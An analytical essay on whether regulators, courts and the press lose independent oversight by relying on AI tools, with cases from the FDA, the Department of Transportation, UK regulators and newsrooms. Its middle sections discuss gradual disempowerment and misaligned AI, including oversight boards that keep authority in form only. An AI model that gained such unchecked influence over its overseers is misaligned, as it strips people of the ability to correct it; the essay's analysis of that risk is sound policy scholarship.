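# Dependence of regulators, courts and the press on AI tools as a threat to independent oversight

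## The three kinds of oversight body and the AI tools they use

Regulatory agencies, courts and news organisations are oversight bodies, which are institutions whose job is to check others. A bank regulator inspects banks, a court hears a citizen's claim against a ministry or a company, and a newspaper publishes information that a mayor would prefer to keep private. In recent years, people in all three kinds of body have begun to do part of this work with AI tools. A handful of companies supply most of the models behind those tools, and these companies are themselves powerful actors that oversight bodies have to check. This raises the concern that an oversight body could lose the ability to form its own view, above all about AI.

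### How each body checks others

A regulator is a public agency with legal power over an industry. It can demand documents, inspect premises and order changes. One example is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. Under its manual *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), examiners plan their work around the bank's particular risks, request records, question managers, and test transactions to see whether the bank's controls work. Testing matters because much of the evidence comes from the bank itself. If managers have restricted access to the books, or key accounts do not balance, the manual prescribes verification procedures to confirm that assets and debts exist and that the books record them properly. The examiner-in-charge discusses significant findings with a supervisory office before presenting them to the bank's managers,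 and the bank's board later receives a written report. Examiners keep the documents that support their conclusions as work papers, so a colleague can retrace the reasoning.

A bank that disagrees with its rating can appeal, as the OCC's *Appeals Process for National Banks and Federal Savings Associations* explains, and firms can often ask a court to review an agency's decision. But a bank has no reason to appeal when the examiner has been too lenient, so those mistakes tend to come out late, when something goes wrong. *Supervisory screening with large language models* (Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil, 2026) describes a bond prospectus in which Credit Suisse had added a condition that the Swiss capital rule did not contain. The extra wording had little effect for years. Then in March 2023 the Swiss regulator ordered the bank to write off about 16.5 billion francs of such bonds, and the bondholders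 went to court over what the condition meant.

In the common-law tradition of the United States and Britain, courts gather very little evidence themselves. The parties bring the documents and witnesses, each side attacks the other's case, and a judge, sometimes with a jury, decides on that record. Judges and their law clerks do research the law themselves, looking up statutes and earlier decisions. The judge usually explains an important ruling in a written opinion. The losing side can appeal to a higher court, so its lawyers have a strong incentive to search the opinion for errors.

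News organisations have hardly any power to compel anyone beyond the right to request public records. Reporters rely on interviews, leaked papers, official documents and their own observations, and editors decide which stories to pursue and print. There is no formal appeal process. Errors come to light through complaints from a story's subject, letters from readers, libel suits or conflicting reports from rival outlets, and the outlet then publishes a correction. A rival's report is a useful check only if its reporters investigated the story independently.

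### How one model reaches three offices

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. To answer a question, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers so that it follows instructions.

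That procedure does not include looking up facts. Legal citations have a recognisable form, so a language model can produce one with believable parties and page number for a case that no court ever decided. False content that an AI tool presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

The program also picks among likely continuations partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Perez-Cruz and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, to compare the bond prospectuses of ten large European banks with the capital rules, and ran each comparison five times to account for this variation. Of the 193 distinct discrepancies the model reported, 45 appeared in all five runs and 56 in only one. A single run would have given a supervisor a list that depended partly on chance.

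A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which many different products run. Supplier here means either the company that provides such a model or a company that provides a product built on it. The product maker typically writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to a collection of documents and builds the user interface. Many products make this connection through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the collection for relevant passages and passes them to the model with the question, so that the model can use and cite them in its answer. This makes hallucination less likely, but the search can return the wrong passages and the model can still misstate the right ones. In *Starting with the basics*, Prenio (2025) surveyed 42 financial authorities for the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks. The two obstacles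 that respondents cited most often to integrating such tools into supervision were inaccurate output and getting staff to accept the tools.

OpenAI's models are easily available to regulators, courts and newsrooms. US agencies can buy ChatGPT Enterprise through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchaser. GSA's *Buy SI*, a web page for agency buyers on which SI stands for "super intelligence", lists it beside products from Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and xAI. Some judges use ChatGPT directly, and others may use OpenAI's models through a legal research service. LexisNexis' *General Availability of Lexis with Protégé Sets New Standard* names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the sources of the general models in its Protégé product, which is among the tools in the questionnaire used for Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*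 (2026). OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI to advance their vital missions* (2026) lists the Associated Press, Politico, Le Monde and many others as users of its technology. OpenAI is describing its own customers, so its account is a fair guide to who uses the models but not to how well they work.

An inspector, a law clerk and a reporter could therefore be using one company's models through products with different names and no visible connection. The model versions may differ, and the products have different instructions and document collections.

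The market for legal AI products is even more concentrated. Judges prefer AI inside an established research platform to a general chatbot, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Two publishers, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, own the best-known platforms. Thomson Reuters built the new version of its legal assistant, CoCounsel Legal, on Anthropic's toolkit for agents, which are software that carries out tasks in many steps (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Thomson Reuters also owns the research service Westlaw and the news agency Reuters, so it is both a supplier to courts and a news organisation.

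Oversight bodies can use some AI tools that don't depend on the large AI companies' models. In August 2026 Thomson Reuters (2026) also launched its own model, Thomson, after spending $40 million on further training of an open-source model with material that included Westlaw and Reuters content. The company fully controls Thomson, but CoCounsel Legal initially uses it for bulk document review and uses other companies' models for other tasks. Some agencies build tools themselves. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* describes dozens of systems at the US central bank, whose staff developed nearly all of those already in use. Most use older statistical or text-sorting methods rather than foundation models. However, the inventory also lists chatbots, some of them external, for first drafts and summaries of long reports, with between 1,001 and 5,000 users or licences.

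### What people hand over, and what they still see

Oversight bodies use AI tools for five kinds of task: search, summary, analysis, drafting, and choosing what to investigate. These tasks differ in how much of the original material the person doing the work still sees.

Search tools leave the user the most original material to read. The Federal Reserve has a search engine for bank examiners that returns documents "in original unaltered form", so examiners read the documents themselves. Newer tools search by meaning instead of by exact words. Digiday's *Inside The New York Times’ AI newsroom strategy* gives the example of an election interference group whose members never used a phrase like "spread misinformation", so a keyword search of their meeting transcripts would have found nothing. The New York Times also used AI to search roughly three million pages from the Justice Department's files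 on Jeffrey Epstein, and its reporters check every quotation and finding against the primary documents before publication. These checks protect readers from false findings, but they cannot reveal pages that the search failed to return.

Someone who relies on an AI summary reads the tool's wording instead of the document's. The original is often easy to open, but whether anyone reads it depends on office rules and time. The Federal Reserve uses software to summarise each public comment on proposed regulations, and staff still review every comment in full. According to OpenAI, the Philadelphia Inquirer's tool Scribe condenses transcripts of public meetings across dozens of municipalities and school districts. A regional paper could hardly send a reporter to every meeting, so for many of them the summary may be all that any journalist sees.

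In analysis, the tool applies a test to the material and returns a verdict, score or label. Prenio reports that one authority is developing software to process the minutes of bank board meetings and rate how far each director dominates the discussion. The tool's design determines how much of the underlying material the user sees. In the bond comparison by Perez-Cruz and colleagues, the expert sees the passage from the rule beside the passage from the prospectus, with a short explanation of the difference, and can judge whether the explanation is right. A bare score for a director's dominance gives a supervisor much less basis for challenging it. In both designs, unflagged material goes unread unless someone chooses to read it, and Perez-Cruz and colleagues say that authorities would have to measure how often the tool misses important differences before using the method routinely.

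A drafting tool gives its user a finished text. Prenio found that financial supervisors already use chatbots to draft and edit inspection reports, decision documents and letters to the firms they supervise. The Associated Press uses AI to convert its articles into broadcast scripts. Judges use AI less for drafting. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that fewer than 5% use it to draft or edit case documents, and that legal research and document review are the common uses. A person who reviews a draft sees its claims and conclusions, but has to go back to the file to find out what the draft left out.

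When AI selects which files people review, they may never see the ones it leaves out. The FDA, which regulates food and medicines in the United States, uses its AI tool Elsa to identify high-priority inspection targets. According to the law firm Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months*, the agency also uses AI to flag low-risk facilities as candidates for a one-day inspection, a short screening visit meant to supplement standard inspections. Inspectors can widen the inspection once they are on site, which lets them examine more of the facilities they visit. Newsrooms also use AI for selection. Scribe ranks developments by newsworthiness, using criteria written by the Inquirer's reporters and editors, and Willison (2026) quotes a Nieman Lab report on how AI summaries of podcasts prompted New York Times journalists to cover a story. Most judges cannot choose their cases, so this task rarely arises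 for them.

One tool can do several of these jobs. A payments regulator in the survey by Prenio receives long audit reports from many firms. Its tool extracts the text, summarises it by topic, grades each firm's compliance and shows the results on a dashboard. The dashboard helps supervisors decide which firms to examine next, and they could make that decision without opening any of the reports.

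### Use, reliance and dependence

Two offices can run the same software and rely on it very differently. A bank examiner, for example, may at first read the loan files and write her own summary, then ask a language model whether she has missed anything. If it flags a page, she reads that page and decides from what is there. She uses the tool but doesn't depend on it, because without it her report would be much the same, perhaps with one more omission.

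A year later, the examiner has the model produce the summary and reads only that. The amount and condition of the material help explain why. *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-assisted extraction on a real task that covered thousands of pages of large banks' public disclosures, in which the information was uneven and incomplete. The examiner's rating of the bank now depends on what the summary includes. This is reliance, meaning that the tool's output shapes her work. She could still open the files if something looked odd, and she would know how to read them.

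Some years later, the colleagues who learned the job on paper have retired. Their successors have only worked from summaries, the office has shortened its timetable to match, and the index to the files exists only inside the product. Nobody can read the files without the tool. If the supplier withdrew it or doubled its price, examinations would stop or become a formality. This is dependence, meaning reliance that a body can no longer end without serious loss of function. It is a condition of the whole office, and it can develop without anyone deciding on it.

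The examiner's office is dependent in this sense because it has lost an ability it used to have. A task can be impossible by hand without creating that kind of dependence. No newsroom could read three million pages in a week, even with trained staff, and a paper that lost its search tool would go back to the reporting it did before.

Statements about how a body uses AI often don't show which of these conditions it is in. Most US financial regulators told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that AI outputs inform staff decisions but are never the sole basis for them. Our examiner could truthfully have said the same in both her first year and her second. The survey by Prenio is more informative. It found that in early 2025 most authorities with such tools left their use to the discretion of staff, and only one had an application that was necessary to complete a supervisory process. Use has since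 spread quickly, to about three quarters of the 35 institutions in Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026), but that figure only counts users. Even a compulsory tool does not prove dependence, since staff may still be able to do the step by hand. Staff can also become unable to work without a tool that is optional.

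## What independence means, and the argument that AI use threatens it

An office can depend on a tool without losing its independence, as courts depend on electricity. Whether relying on AI is more worrying depends on what independence means, and people often confuse at least four senses of the word.

### Four senses of independence

A body has legal independence when nobody may tell it how to decide a case. It has financial independence when its income does not come from the parties it oversees. It has intellectual independence when it can reach its own conclusions, which requires access to the facts, staff who understand them and enough time. It has statistical independence when its errors coincide with those of the party it oversees no more often than they would by chance.

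Independence in the statistical sense matters because it affects how many errors a second check catches, even when the checker's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a bank's own controls miss 10% of its bad loans, and an examiner who checks the same loans also misses 10%. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given bad loan is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the examiner misses exactly the loans that the bank missed, the chance is 10% and the examination catches nothing new.

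A body can have some of these kinds of independence and lack the rest. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of the most advanced AI, notes that the US aviation regulator left Boeing to check its own 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. The regulator had the legal power to refuse the aircraft and did not depend on Boeing for money, but it had not reached its own conclusion about the parts that Boeing had checked. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a similar gap in the oversight of AI, where regulators can order an evaluation but rarely have the expertise to design its criteria.

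Arthur Andersen had a different weakness when it audited Enron. Its accountants had the training to judge Enron's books, but Enron paid the firm millions, and the firm approved the books. An audit unit inside a government agency may have public funding and able staff but still answer to the official whose work it reviews. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which proposes such units for agencies that use AI, concedes that the auditors may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review.

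Those blind spots are a statistical problem that separate bosses and budgets do not fix, because two teams that learned the same method can make the same mistake. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) applies this point to AI agents, which may share a model, training data and systematic errors even when they look independent, so their agreement may be weak evidence. Unrelated errors help only when the checker is also reasonably accurate. An examiner who rejected loans at random would be statistically independent of the bank but useless as a check on it.

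### Hard cases

A drug company designs and pays for the trial of its own drug, then gives the results to the regulator. In the United States, it also pays the FDA a fee to review the application. The FDA therefore fails the financial test of independence and, on a strict reading, the intellectual one too. But its statisticians can rerun the analysis from the patient records, and its inspectors can visit the hospitals where the trial took place. Where the evidence comes from matters less than who controls the means of testing it, although reanalysis cannot answer questions that the trial was not designed to study.

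A judge who relies on a commercial legal database is in a better position, because court decisions are mostly public, the publisher usually has no stake in the case, and the judge can read the decisions directly. But the judge's errors may not be statistically independent of the lawyers' errors. The judge and the lawyers on both sides may all search Westlaw, so they could all miss a precedent that its editors have filed under the wrong heading. This dependence would look much worse if Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, were a party to the lawsuit.

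A newspaper may print agency copy, meaning stories it buys from a service such as the Associated Press. The mayor it covers cannot give it orders and does not fund it. If the agency's reporter did their own reporting, the paper's errors need not match the mayor's either. But they will match those of every other paper that printed the story, so a hundred papers provide only one check on the mayor. Oversight bodies therefore need statistical independence from one another as well as from the party they oversee. If they all make the same mistakes, none of them will catch what another has missed.

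### What AI tools add

Oversight bodies depended on outsiders long before they used language models. An antitrust lawyer could write the case against Microsoft in Microsoft Word without harming the case, because a word processor does not propose arguments. A database or a news agency contributes more, but mostly information. A language model can also do some of the reasoning by selecting what is relevant, weighing it and suggesting conclusions.

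This matters most at the steps that used to make oversight independent. The FDA reviewer can work from the company's data because she tests it with her own methods. If she asks a model to look for weaknesses in the trial, and the company used the same model to prepare its application, her test may miss the same problems the application did. A shared model can also introduce the same error in institutions that previously had little in common. An editorial error in Westlaw did not affect the wire services, but a flaw in one foundation model could affect a regulator's report, a court's research and the newspaper's account of both.

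When the overseen party is an AI company, AI tools add to an already severe dependence. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe how the leading AI companies largely control outside evaluations of their systems, including what is tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public gets to read. Evaluators have had limited access to details of the models and very little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with privileges like those of employees, but tensions over publishing the findings have already arisen. The same month, California passed a law that lets the state designate organisations as independent verifiers but does not require developers to use one. An agency that uses the evaluated company's model to help it read an evaluation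 depends on that company for both the evidence and part of the reasoning about it.

### The argument in five premises

The case against AI use in oversight bodies is a chain of claims, and each could turn out to be false.

1. Oversight needs an independent vantage point, which is the ability to reach and test a conclusion by means that the overseen party does not supply or control. The evidence against this would be oversight bodies that work entirely with the overseen party's material and methods and still catch as many violations as bodies with their own. The 737 MAX points the other way, but it is one case.

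2. Overseers increasingly reason with tools made by an industry they oversee. Usage records would refute this if they showed that staff use the tools only for search and transcription, or that agencies are moving to models they run themselves. The premise is also literally false of much oversight. OpenAI is not a bank, so an examiner who uses ChatGPT is not using a tool from the industry she examines. The premise fits agencies that police competition, privacy or AI safety, judges in lawsuits against AI companies, and reporters who cover those companies. For everyone else, much depends on whether the overseen firm uses the same models.

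3. This use correlates errors, shifts judgment, erodes expertise or gives suppliers leverage. Any one of the four would be enough, so a refutation needs four negative results. Researchers would have to find that an overseer's errors overlap with the firm's no more with AI than without it, and that reviewers catch planted errors in an AI draft as often as in a colleague's. They would also have to find that long-term users still do the work as well without the tool, and that agencies are as strict with their own suppliers as with other companies.

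4. The loss is hard to notice from inside. Staff assess the tool's output with judgment that the tool has helped to form, and when two products built on one model agree, the agreement looks like confirmation. An agency could test this premise by planting known errors in its files. If its ordinary quality reviews and appeals brought most of them to light within a few months, the premise would be wrong.

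5. The loss is costly to reverse. An agency that gave up its AI tool and was soon working as well as before, at modest cost, would count against this, and several such agencies would refute it. Supplier outages and cancelled contracts offer natural tests.

The argument that AI use threatens independence is alarming because the alleged damage is hidden and lasting. If an oversight body could see the damage and easily undo it, AI use would be an ordinary management problem. The general literature supports both claims mainly with reasoning. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that each gain in efficiency deepens dependence on AI and that people lose the skills to take back control, until switching the systems off would be as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. They offer no measurements. They also attribute the growing dependence to competition, because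 organisations that refuse AI fall behind those that accept it. That describes newspapers fairly well, but a court does not close because another court is faster. The pressure on courts and regulators is more likely to come from firms that use AI to send them more and longer filings.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, estimates how long the loss would take. In Sahoo's model, repeated crises draw money and experts away from long-term work, and an institution whose human capacity falls below a certain level lacks the resources to rebuild it. The simulation reaches that point in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people have formal procedures for contesting AI decisions. Sahoo based these numbers on assumptions about a future with AI far more capable than today's and did not fit them to the record of any real agency, so they show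 little more than that the scenario is coherent.

### Gradual disempowerment

The five premises are a narrower version of an argument that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) first circulated in January 2025, in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence gradually, without any AI plotting, because machines become the more competitive choice for work, decisions and even companionship. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead involve a sudden loss of control to systems that seek power.

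*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, breaks the argument into six claims. Economies and governments roughly serve human interests, partly because they depend on human labour and thought, as well as on votes and consumer demand. As they come to rely on AI instead, they become less tied to those interests. AI may also win key roles because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly than people would. Problems in one system then spread to others, as when a powerful industry influences a government, and the loss of human influence could eventually become permanent.

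A government that needs people to pay taxes and staff its offices has a reason to keep them reasonably content. That reason weakens when machines provide the revenue and the labour, so citizens lose a source of bargaining power that does not depend on elections. Politicians might still make decisions in name while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.

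Kulveit and colleagues expect that oversight boards could survive this process in form only. A board would still meet and have the authority to say no, but its members would no longer understand the decisions well enough to change them. Better reviewers may not solve the problem, because once AI systems make decisions too complex for people to follow, the board needs AI to review them and so relies on the kind of system it is supposed to check. Such a board has kept its legal independence but lost its intellectual independence, and the loss would not be visible in its statute.

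Later work helps distinguish this condition from ordinary use of AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also describes formal authority that outlasts real influence, but locates the existential danger in the permanent loss of the means to challenge and revise decisions. An AI system can take over a task from people without causing that loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, likewise holds that deferring to AI is not inherently a problem. It suggests the problem could begin when people working with AI outcompete people working alone, even though the values in the joint work have drifted from what people would have produced by themselves. For example, an inspectorate might favour inspectors who use AI by promoting whoever closes the most files.

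Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, reach a harsher conclusion about the rule of law and the free press. They argue that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people, and they call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, highlights their warning that AI in legal decisions will destroy the accountability that comes from people giving reasons for their judgments. This is a serious objection to judges signing opinions written by AI, but a much weaker one to judges using AI to find cases and then writing the reasons themselves. Few federal judges in the United States say that they draft with AI.

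### Objections and replies

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, gives the most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks that the convincing versions of their story either need misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intended, or end with a small group of people in charge. The heads of governments and AI companies, he argues, would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and are few enough to coordinate. He guesses that an outcome in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but everyone is disempowered is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

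Defenders of the paper reply that a state's AI systems would serve the state as an institution, and the people nominally in charge might only approve what the systems produce. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Critics answer that British kings were well aware of losing their power, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This dispute matters less for oversight bodies than it seems. A large part of the job of regulators, courts and newspapers is to prevent a few people from holding unchecked power, so oversight will still have failed if Davidson is right about where the process ends.

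Davidson also doubts that handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and an aligned AI could do better. By this reasoning, a regulator should use the most accurate reviewer available, and AI may well improve scrutiny in many cases. A defender of the paper could reply that it matters whom the AI is aligned to. A model could do just what its developer wants, honestly and well, and still be a poor judge of whether that developer has broken the law. Aligning a model more closely with its developer therefore does not give a regulator an independent view of the developer.

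Another objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. People will understand it better as it unfolds, and Davidson expects them to have powerful AI to help. 80,000 Hours lists a similar argument among the reasons for doubting that the problem is pressing. Defenders of the paper complain that specialists who are optimistic in this way tend to assume that some other part of society, usually one they know less well, will deal with the problem. Regulators, courts and the press are the obvious candidates. If they are losing the ability to notice such problems, the extra time is less useful. Whether they are losing it is an empirical question that an abstract argument about gradual change cannot settle.

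Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one treat technology as the driving force and people as passive. In these scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society moves towards disaster without organised opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them and act on it, leading to conflict and countermobilisation that could slow or reverse the process.

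This objection is stronger for some oversight bodies than for others, because it depends on whether anyone outside the body has both a reason to object and a way to find the error. Losing litigants and the subjects of news stories often have both. But a bank will not complain that an AI summary made its examiner too lenient, and its depositors do not know there is anything to complain about.

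## AI use in regulatory agencies

How far these arguments apply to regulators depends on what their staff do with AI. In 2023 some agencies allowed very little AI use. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, blocked ChatGPT that May while it assessed the legal and security risks. GAO found that by May 2025 US financial regulators were using various kinds of AI to identify risks, support research, and detect reporting errors and possible legal violations. In June the FDA gave all its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, and by December it said that more than 70% of them used it (Mendez, 2025, *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*).

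A figure like 70% doesn't distinguish tidying up an email from assessing a new drug. Yearly inventories of AI uses, like the Federal Reserve's, at least list the tasks. The 2025 inventory of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, includes an assistant for questions about ethics policy and an agent that helps answer requests for public records, according to a summary by DistilINFO. The ethics assistant does routine office work, but the records agent affects what citizens can find out about their government. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) notes that many of the uses agencies now report involve writing regulations. AI is therefore used in work that decides outcomes, although the inventories don't show how much of that work it does.

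### Four British regulators

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four UK regulators. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates communications and online safety. All four have given their staff AI productivity tools. Over the year to June 2026 they also held six sessions to compare their more specialised tools, and the forum published the findings (DRCF, 2026).

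The CMA has gone furthest in using AI to choose targets. It developed an AI agent that goes through a website as a shopper would and records each step. The agent looks for practices such as drip pricing, in which a seller advertises a low price and adds compulsory fees during checkout. The CMA says this work helped it open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to a hundred others.

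This work has consequences, but the CMA is in a fairly strong position because the evidence comes from the public website rather than the company's own account of itself. An official can repeat the purchase to see whether the fee appears, and the company can dispute the finding. The weakness, as with other screening tools, is that the agent can wrongly clear a site.

The FCA ran a short pilot on "sludge", or design that makes it hard for customers to do things like cancel a subscription. Its staff normally test for this by clicking through websites themselves. In the pilot, language models simulated different kinds of customer and completed many audits quickly. But they misread some web pages and needed careful instructions to give consistent results, and the FCA concluded that people still had to check the output.

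The DRCF is vaguer about Ofcom and the ICO. Ofcom audits how online services handle sign-up, user reports and features that keep people on the site, and the ICO monitors the use of cookies across many websites, but the DRCF does not explain AI's role in either. It also describes a retrieval-augmented tool that one unnamed regulator uses on internal forms and their attachments.

Several of the four agencies test a tool before they let more staff use it. They define the task, write test questions, collect the relevant documents and prepare reference answers. They then score the tool's answers for accuracy, style and substance, and pass or fail it against a set threshold. When instructions work on one set of documents, staff also try them on a different set, in case the first success depended on those particular documents.

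These precautions are sensible, and many offices take fewer with new software. But the regulators found that the reference answers take a long time to write and that the method works best when the requirements are easy to state. An official can write down in advance the right answer to whether a checkout page adds a compulsory fee, but not to whether a merger will harm competition in five years. The tests are therefore weakest for judgments like the one about the merger, where an independent view matters most.

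The DRCF publishes no test scores and does not name the models behind the tools, even for tools built in-house. Some of the models may therefore come from technology companies that the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom oversee.

### AI in American rulemaking

The Administrative Procedure Act governs how US agencies make, change and repeal rules. An agency usually publishes a proposal with its reasons, invites public comments, responds to the significant ones and issues a final rule. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and judges can strike it down if the agency did not reason properly from the evidence. Agencies have begun to use AI at each stage before the lawsuit.

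The first stage of rulemaking is deciding which rules to change. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, proposed using AI to remove half of all federal regulations. Its tool SweetREX, which runs mainly on Google's Gemini model, reviewed more than a thousand sections of the housing department's rules. Goodwin and Salem report in *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment, that only staff who disagreed with a recommendation had to justify themselves in writing. DOGE also reportedly used the tool to write all of the deregulatory measures at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects bank customers and borrowers.

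There is a reasonable case for a more modest use of AI. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* argues that AI is well suited to searching the federal code for duplicated rules and for rules that depart from their underlying statutes. Staff would then know where to concentrate. This use resembles a search tool, because an official can check the rule against the statute. The office, by contrast, treated SweetREX's recommendations as correct until someone argued otherwise.

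The second stage is drafting. ProPublica obtained records of plans to draft rules with AI at the Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals, and interviewed six of its staff. In December 2025 a presenter showed more than a hundred employees how the department's version of Gemini could draft a proposed rule, and one attendee recalled him saying that it could do 80% to 90% of the work. The sample document appeared to lack the text of the regulation. At a later meeting the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "We want good enough," according to meeting notes. He also said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days.

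One employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Mike Horton, formerly its acting chief AI officer, likened the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. Other officials doubted that the department was as far ahead as it said, and one called its boasts marketing. The department's ambition is well documented, but it is unclear how many rules Gemini has drafted. Yildirim (2026) notes in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* that contractors for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also use AI to speed up rule changes.

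The third stage is reading the public's comments. A controversial proposal can attract thousands. Contractors used to sort them by hand, photocopying comments, cutting them up and filing the pieces by topic, as the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses generative AI to label each commenter as for, against or neutral, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their tone.

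Labels such as "opposed" are poorly suited to rulemaking, because an agency has to respond to significant arguments however many people make them. A single engineer's letter explaining why a valve will fail in cold weather counts for more than ten thousand form letters, but the label "opposed" leaves out the explanation.

Summaries keep more of the argument, but they are hard to check. Ascher proposes that agencies should not use AI for tasks where checking the answer takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a model's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one court case, but checking that it is consistent with every relevant precedent means doing the research again. Summarizing comments may also be too hard to check, because the only sure way to find a missing argument is to read all the comments. Ascher suggests that the agency could instead test the tool on past rulemakings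 and compare its summaries with the analysis that staff made at the time.

In early 2024, Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, had its staff and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, summarise the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors scored the summaries without knowing that AI had written some of them. The staff's summaries earned 81% of the available marks and the model's earned 47%. Current models are far stronger, so the scores are out of date. But a regulator can repeat the exercise cheaply, and few other kinds of evidence would show whether its own tool is good enough.

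### Can a court review the reasoning?

In August 2026, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with AI, SEJ reported. The law requires an agency to show reasoned decision-making, but it is generally impossible to trace how current AI systems reach their conclusions. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the US trade union federation, made the same point at a panel covered by Government Executive. Judges look for a rational link between the evidence and the decision, which an agency cannot show if nobody can reconstruct one of the steps.

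Goodwin and Salem add that an agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. A model trained on internet forums may have absorbed prejudices that an official could never lawfully cite. If those prejudices influence its recommendation, the agency has relied on them without knowing it. Agencies mostly buy AI under rules for ordinary commercial goods, which give them little power to demand details of how a supplier trained its model. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to negotiate contracts that secure these details. The details would help a court see what the model could have absorbed, but not why it recommended repealing a particular rule.

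These are predictions, and Goodwin and Salem cite no case in which a court struck down a rule on this ground. The danger to agencies may also be smaller than it sounds. Officials' minds are opaque too, and courts seldom probe them, looking instead at the agency's process and the explanation in the record. If staff can give their own reasons and point to the evidence, it should matter little that a model wrote the first draft.

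Judicial review would catch careless uses of AI, such as an invented citation or an ignored comment, but it would miss some of the worst threats to an agency's independence, because language models are very good at producing plausible explanations. An official could accept a model's recommendation to repeal a rule, ask the same model to write the justification, and send a court a document that reads like careful reasoning. The court might uphold the repeal even though nobody at the agency had thought the matter through.

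The agencies answer these worries as financial regulators answered GAO, by saying that people remain in charge. The presenter at the Department of Transportation said that staff would correct Gemini's errors. A department lawyer promoted the tools as a way to work "better and faster". The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

Ascher gives the more considered version of this defence. Senior officials have always delegated work to fallible juniors and managed the risk with clear instructions and careful review, and on this view they can treat AI the same way. The comparison holds only if the reviewers have time, so Ascher argues that staff capacity for checking should limit how much AI text an agency produces. The Department of Transportation's targets conflict with this advice. A supervisor can learn the subject and ask questions during the four months a junior lawyer spends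 on a draft, but not during the 20 minutes AI takes to produce one. The department had also lost more than a hundred lawyers in the preceding year.

### The Food and Drug Administration's Elsa

In June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, an AI tool built on Anthropic's Claude, to help employees work faster, from scientific reviewers to field investigators. Its early tasks included summarising reports of side effects and writing code for databases, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025). Elsa ran in a section of Amazon's cloud for sensitive government data, and the FDA said the tool was not trained on drug companies' confidential submissions.

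Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, quoted a reviewer who said that Elsa, the agency's AI tool, had cut a task from two or three days to six minutes. Officials who spoke anonymously to RAPS (2025), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, were less impressed. One said that Elsa's information stopped at April 2024 and that it named a previous commissioner when staff asked who ran the agency.

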